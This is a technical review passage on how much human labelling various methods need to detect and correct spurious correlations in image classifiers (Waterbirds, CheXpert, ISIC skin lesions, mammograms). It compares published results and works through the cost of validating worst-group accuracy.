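CFKD needs no group labels, but a teacher must judge the images it generates. If it generates four images for each of 1,000 originals, the teacher makes 4,000 judgments, whereas labelling the spurious feature in every original would take only 1,000. The teacher's judgments can also be harder. Most people could sort tissue images by colour cast, but only a pathologist can say whether a generated image still shows a tumour.

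CFKD can reveal a spurious feature that nobody knew about, which labeling cannot do because annotators must already know what to label. CFKD therefore saves work mainly when the spurious feature is unknown.

The large experiments have not measured how much human effort is needed. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) says the teacher would be a domain expert in practice, but it uses oracle models in its experiments, as Delzer and Bender did. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also allows a teacher based on clusters formed in advance. Such a teacher might replace thousands of separate judgments with a few decisions about clusters, if the clusters are accurate.

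### Stretching forty group labels

Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, labelled only ten images from each of four groups by hand. They used CLIP, or a medical version of it, to estimate the remaining labels. For each value $s$ of the spurious feature, such as "ruler" or "no ruler", they averaged the representations of the 20 labelled images to get $\mu_s$. Every other image, with representation $z$, then received the label

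$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_s \; \cos(z, \mu_s),$$

which is the value whose average it resembles most. The AUC of these estimates was 95.4% for the background in Waterbirds, 97.3% for medical devices in CheXpert chest X-rays and 80.9% for rulers in skin pictures from ISIC 2020.

A simple correction uses the estimated labels to give images from rare groups more weight when training a linear classifier. SpurCon also trains a small network on top of the encoder to give similar representations to images of the same class that differ in the spurious feature, especially if they show the same patient or bird species. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

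| Classifier | Waterbirds | CheXpert | ISIC 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no correction | 58.1 | 35.6 | 0.0 |
| Linear, reweighted | 79.4 | 71.0 | 58.6 |
| SpurCon | 87.1 | 73.0 | 65.0 |

Reweighting alone accounts for 73% to 95% of the improvement, so the estimated labels matter more than the new training method.

The method tolerates some mistakes in the labels, though less than Nadir and colleagues suggest. When they made 20% of the expert labels on ISIC 2020 wrong, SpurCon's worst-group accuracy fell to 58.9%. That is only 0.3 points above the reweighted linear classifier, though they count it as better. With 20% errors in the estimated labels, accuracy fell to 54.7%, below that classifier.

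Counting only the forty labels also understates the work, because someone has to find the images first. Only 221 of the 17,492 healthy X-rays available for training and validation in CheXpert show a medical device. A person picking healthy X-rays at random would have to look at about 790 to find ten with a device. Finding ten X-rays of a collapsed lung without a device would mean looking at about 240 more. CheXpert already records devices, but a hospital without such records would have to do this search.

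### Finding artifacts without artifact labels

Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, wanted a vision-language model to propose useful concepts without any labels. The model writes 16 descriptions of each image, and CLIP scores every description $c$ by how well it fits its own image $x$ compared with the other images in the batch:

$$R(c, x) = \log \frac{\exp(t_c \cdot v_x / \tau)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(t_c \cdot v_{x'} / \tau)}.$$

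$t_c$ and $v_x$ are CLIP's representations of the description and the image, and $\tau$ controls how much small differences count. "Blurred green background" scores low because it fits many nature photographs, while a precise description of a bird's wing bars scores higher. The model is then trained to favour the higher-scoring descriptions. Ten rounds of this on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals took 176 GPU-hours.

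Xiang and colleagues then ran the model on 29,967 skin pictures, some of which had the coloured patches that Le and colleagues had studied. Without any information about patches, the model produced concepts such as "green circular patch" and "orange circular marker".

To correct a linear classifier, the researchers grouped the concepts into clusters and kept the ten clusters that best picked out pictures from the collection with patches. They flagged training images that strongly matched any of these clusters. Of the flagged images, 95.5% had the artifact, and the method found 83.4% of all images with it. The researchers then removed the 6,463 flagged images and retrained the classifier.

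The test used malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised, with a patch pasted onto each image. The patch caused an error in 74.9% of cases before the correction and 59.9% after it. The classifier is still badly flawed. Judging by the precision and recall, about 1,200 images with patches remained in the training data, which may be part of the reason.

The method discovered the concepts without group labels, but Xiang and colleagues used group labels for the training images to choose the ten clusters. An engineer with these labels could instead have removed every image with a patch, and the study doesn't report how well that would have worked. A person could also choose the clusters by reading their descriptions, since a green circular patch obviously isn't a sign of a benign lesion. This would save a lot of labelling, but the study didn't test it.

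### Concept labels for a tenth of the patients

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) normally need far more labels than a group-based correction. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation*, Ma and Gilhuijs (2026) tried to reduce the number of labels needed for masses and calcifications in mammograms and for nodules in lung scans. They trained a CBM with concept labels for only some patients. For the others, they used prior knowledge of how common each concept is among benign and malignant cases. For example, if 60% of malignant masses have a spiky outline, training pushes the average prediction for "spiky outline" among malignant masses towards 60%.

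Prior knowledge also sets the starting weights of the last layer, which predicts cancer from the concepts. For concept $k$, the weight is

$$w_k = \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 1) - \mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{malignant} \mid c_k = 0),$$

where $\mathrm{logit}\,p = \ln(p/(1-p))$. Suppose 80% of masses with a spiky outline are malignant, compared with 30% of the others. The weight is then 1.39 + 0.85 = 2.24, so the concept counts as evidence of cancer from the start.

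With concept labels for 10% of patients, the method predicted concepts for masses with an average AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.619 for a standard concept bottleneck model (CBM). It also raised the average AUC for calcifications by 0.137, to 0.787, and for nodules by 0.045, to 0.642. Most of the improvement came from the starting weights.

However, the researchers calculated these priors from the concept labels of the training patients, so the method indirectly used more than 10% of the labels. They also tested priors based on general radiological knowledge, which require no labels. The table gives the average concept AUC when 0%, 5%, 10% or 20% of patients had labels.

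| Task | Standard CBM | Priors from general knowledge | Priors from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masses | 0.585 | 0.681 | 0.716 |
| Calcifications | 0.615 | 0.726 | 0.757 |
| Nodules | 0.547 | 0.626 | 0.629 |

General knowledge provides 73% to 96% of the improvement, so most of the saving is real. However, Ma and Gilhuijs chose one of the settings using concept labels from validation patients, which a hospital with few labels could do less reliably.

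A higher concept AUC may also not mean that the model recognises the concept. A model could match the expected frequencies by predicting "spiky outline" for any mass that looks malignant. This would score above chance because spiky outlines are more common in malignant masses, but the concept would be useless for debugging. The study reports only averages across concepts, which don't rule this out.

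### Using failures to search for training data

An engineer can also use known errors to find new training images, without describing what the errors have in common. In *Data-Centric Debugging*, an early example, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) chose 160 ImageNet classes on which 20 accurate models did poorly. They used 1,031 misclassified images as examples and kept 719 others for testing. They then searched Flickr for the class names and collected about 953,000 images, labeling each with its search term, though these labels were unreliable.

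They then used the vision transformer DINO to find the Flickr pictures most similar to each failure, and added these pictures to the training data. They searched only pictures with the same class name, because otherwise the search often returned similar scenes without the right object.

Retraining with pictures from the targeted search raised accuracy on the held-out failures from 0% to 29.6%. The starting point was 0% because the researchers had selected pictures that the model got wrong. Adding randomly chosen Flickr pictures of the same classes instead raised accuracy to 20.2%, so the targeted search contributed about nine points. Adding all the Flickr pictures gave 23.1%, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary test pictures of these 160 classes from 62.9% to 49.2%, whereas the targeted search raised accuracy on those pictures to 64.6%.

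Nobody had to label groups or concepts, or check the downloaded pictures. But the method needs many roughly labelled images, which exist for frying pans and poodles but usually not for rare diseases. It also doesn't explain what caused the errors.

### Corrections that name no features

Methods that use neither feature names nor group labels pose the strongest challenge to the idea that named features save annotation. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurs every training image and checks whether a fully trained network changes its answer. A network that has learned to classify birds by background still has to memorise the exceptions, and Kumar argues that these memorised answers are more likely to change under blurring.

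On Waterbirds, blurring changed the network's answers for about 70% of the images in the two minority groups, but only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network so that, within each class, the images with changed answers appeared as often as the rest. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for retraining with true group labels. The method achieved 82% of the improvement from true group labels without anyone labelling backgrounds.

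It did so even though only 37% of the flagged images belonged to a minority group. About 39 of the flagged waterbirds were on land and about 37 were on water. When these flagged birds make up half of the waterbirds the network sees, the share of waterbirds on land rises from 5% to about 26%, which makes the background much less useful.

Kumar tested only one dataset, with one training run. The blur may also suit Waterbirds particularly well, because it removes details of the bird but keeps the colours of the background. If the shortcut were a small watermark, blurring would remove it, and the method might flag the wrong images.

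Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, flag an image as a likely exception if the network's representation of it is closer to another class's average than to its own class's average. They then compute a new average for each class, giving the flagged and unflagged groups equal weight. Suppose the "water" value is 5 for birds on water and 1 for birds on land. The ordinary average is 4.8 for waterbirds and 1.2 for landbirds, but the balanced average is 3 for both, so water no longer separates the classes. The method learns to move images towards these balanced averages and retrains the last layer.

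Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.6% to 91.1%, close to Group DRO's 91.4%. On CheXpert, it rose from 31.2% to 70.2%, compared with 74.5% for Group DRO. The method relies on a strong spurious feature, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work for weaker ones.

Researchers may use group labels to choose the settings of a method that is said to need none. Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a network briefly, then trains again with more weight on the images it misclassified. Li and colleagues list it as needing no group labels, while *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists it among the methods that need them for validation. Kumar explains that researchers have to decide when to stop the first round of training, and that they typically do so using validation images with group labels.

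Validation sets can also help by containing plenty of minority images. Delzer and Bender point out that researchers often validate on such sets, either because they arranged them by hand or because the datasets are large. Li and colleagues learned their correction from validation images, so it might work less well for an engineer whose validation set has the same imbalance as the training set.

If the only aim is to raise worst-group accuracy, looking for named features may not reduce the number of labels needed. But the names let an engineer judge whether a correction makes sense. An engineer can't tell from blurring or distances to averages whether the network has stopped relying on a ruler or on a rare but genuine sign of melanoma.

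### What borrowing CLIP costs

Many of the savings above depend on CLIP, whose developers trained it on images with existing text. An engineer who uses CLIP avoids much labelling but also inherits its faults. In the mammogram and lung-scan study, specialised medical versions of CLIP had an average concept AUC of about 0.50 without further training, the same as guessing. CLIP seems much better at recognising backgrounds and medical devices than fine details of tumours. This helps debugging, since many spurious features are things like backgrounds and devices.

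In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma from the representations of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Using an SAE, they found that two of the most influential features for "not melanoma" responded to red or pink backgrounds. When they added red to the test pictures, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Both changes would be expected if the classifier used redness as evidence against melanoma.

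CLIP caused only part of the problem. It provided a feature for redness, but the linear classifier learned from the skin pictures to use that feature as a shortcut. The researchers corrected this with an approach similar to A-ClArC, adding random amounts of the redness direction during training. After this correction, adding red to the pictures lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

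CLIP can classify images without this extra training by comparing them directly with texts. Dreyer and colleagues found that, on ImageNet classes, this method was less vulnerable to spurious correlations than a linear classifier, but more vulnerable to writing in the image and to ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. The same ambiguity can affect any debugging method that uses CLIP to name features, so a person still has to check the names.

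Engineers in a field that CLIP covers poorly could instead train an encoder on their own unlabelled images. Muhia (2022) did this for rice diseases, using a competition dataset that pairs an ordinary photograph of each plant with a near-infrared image. The encoder learned to represent the two images of a plant similarly, without using the disease labels. Muhia then fine-tuned it to distinguish two diseases, "brown" and "blast", from healthy leaves, and announced a project to interpret its representations. The approach is a proposal for settings with little labelled data, and Muhia did not measure whether it would reduce the number of labels needed for debugging.

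### The cost of checking the result

Even a correction that uses no group labels needs some afterwards, to show whether it worked. Suppose 2% of the images belong to the minority group and the engineer wants 50 of them for a test. Someone will have to inspect about

$$\frac{50}{0.02} = 2{,}500$$

images to find them. If the network gets 80% of the 50 right, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057,$$

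or nearly 6 points. The true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 69% and 91%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 400 minority images, and therefore about 20,000 inspections.

Published results have this problem too. The ISIC 2020 test set that Nadir and colleagues used has only 27 malignant lesions with a ruler. If this was the worst group, SpurCon's 65.0% accuracy on it has a standard error of about 9 points. The reported variation of 3.8 points between training runs doesn't include the uncertainty from having so few test images, because every run used the same ones.

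Class labels can shorten the search. Malignant lesions with a ruler make up 0.4% of the ISIC 2020 images available for training and validation, but 24% of the malignant ones. An engineer who looked only at malignant lesions would find 50 with a ruler after inspecting about 200 images, compared with more than 11,000 when searching the whole collection. Labels help less when the minority is rare within a common class. Finding 50 healthy CheXpert X-rays with a medical device would still take about 4,000 inspections.

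An automatic method can also suggest which images to check. On the Waterbirds training images, 37% of those that Kumar's method flagged were in a minority group, so an engineer could find 50 such images by checking about 137 flagged images instead of about 1,000 random ones. But the network's answers on these images would be fragile, so its accuracy on them might be lower than on the group as a whole. The engineer would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged images.

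Editing images avoids the search. An engineer can paste a coloured patch onto any malignant lesion, or put any waterbird on a land background, and know the correct group label from the start. With 400 edited images, the standard error would be 2 points, and nobody would have to inspect 20,000 pictures. But a network may respond differently to pasted patches than to real ones, so the engineer should still test it on as many real examples as possible.
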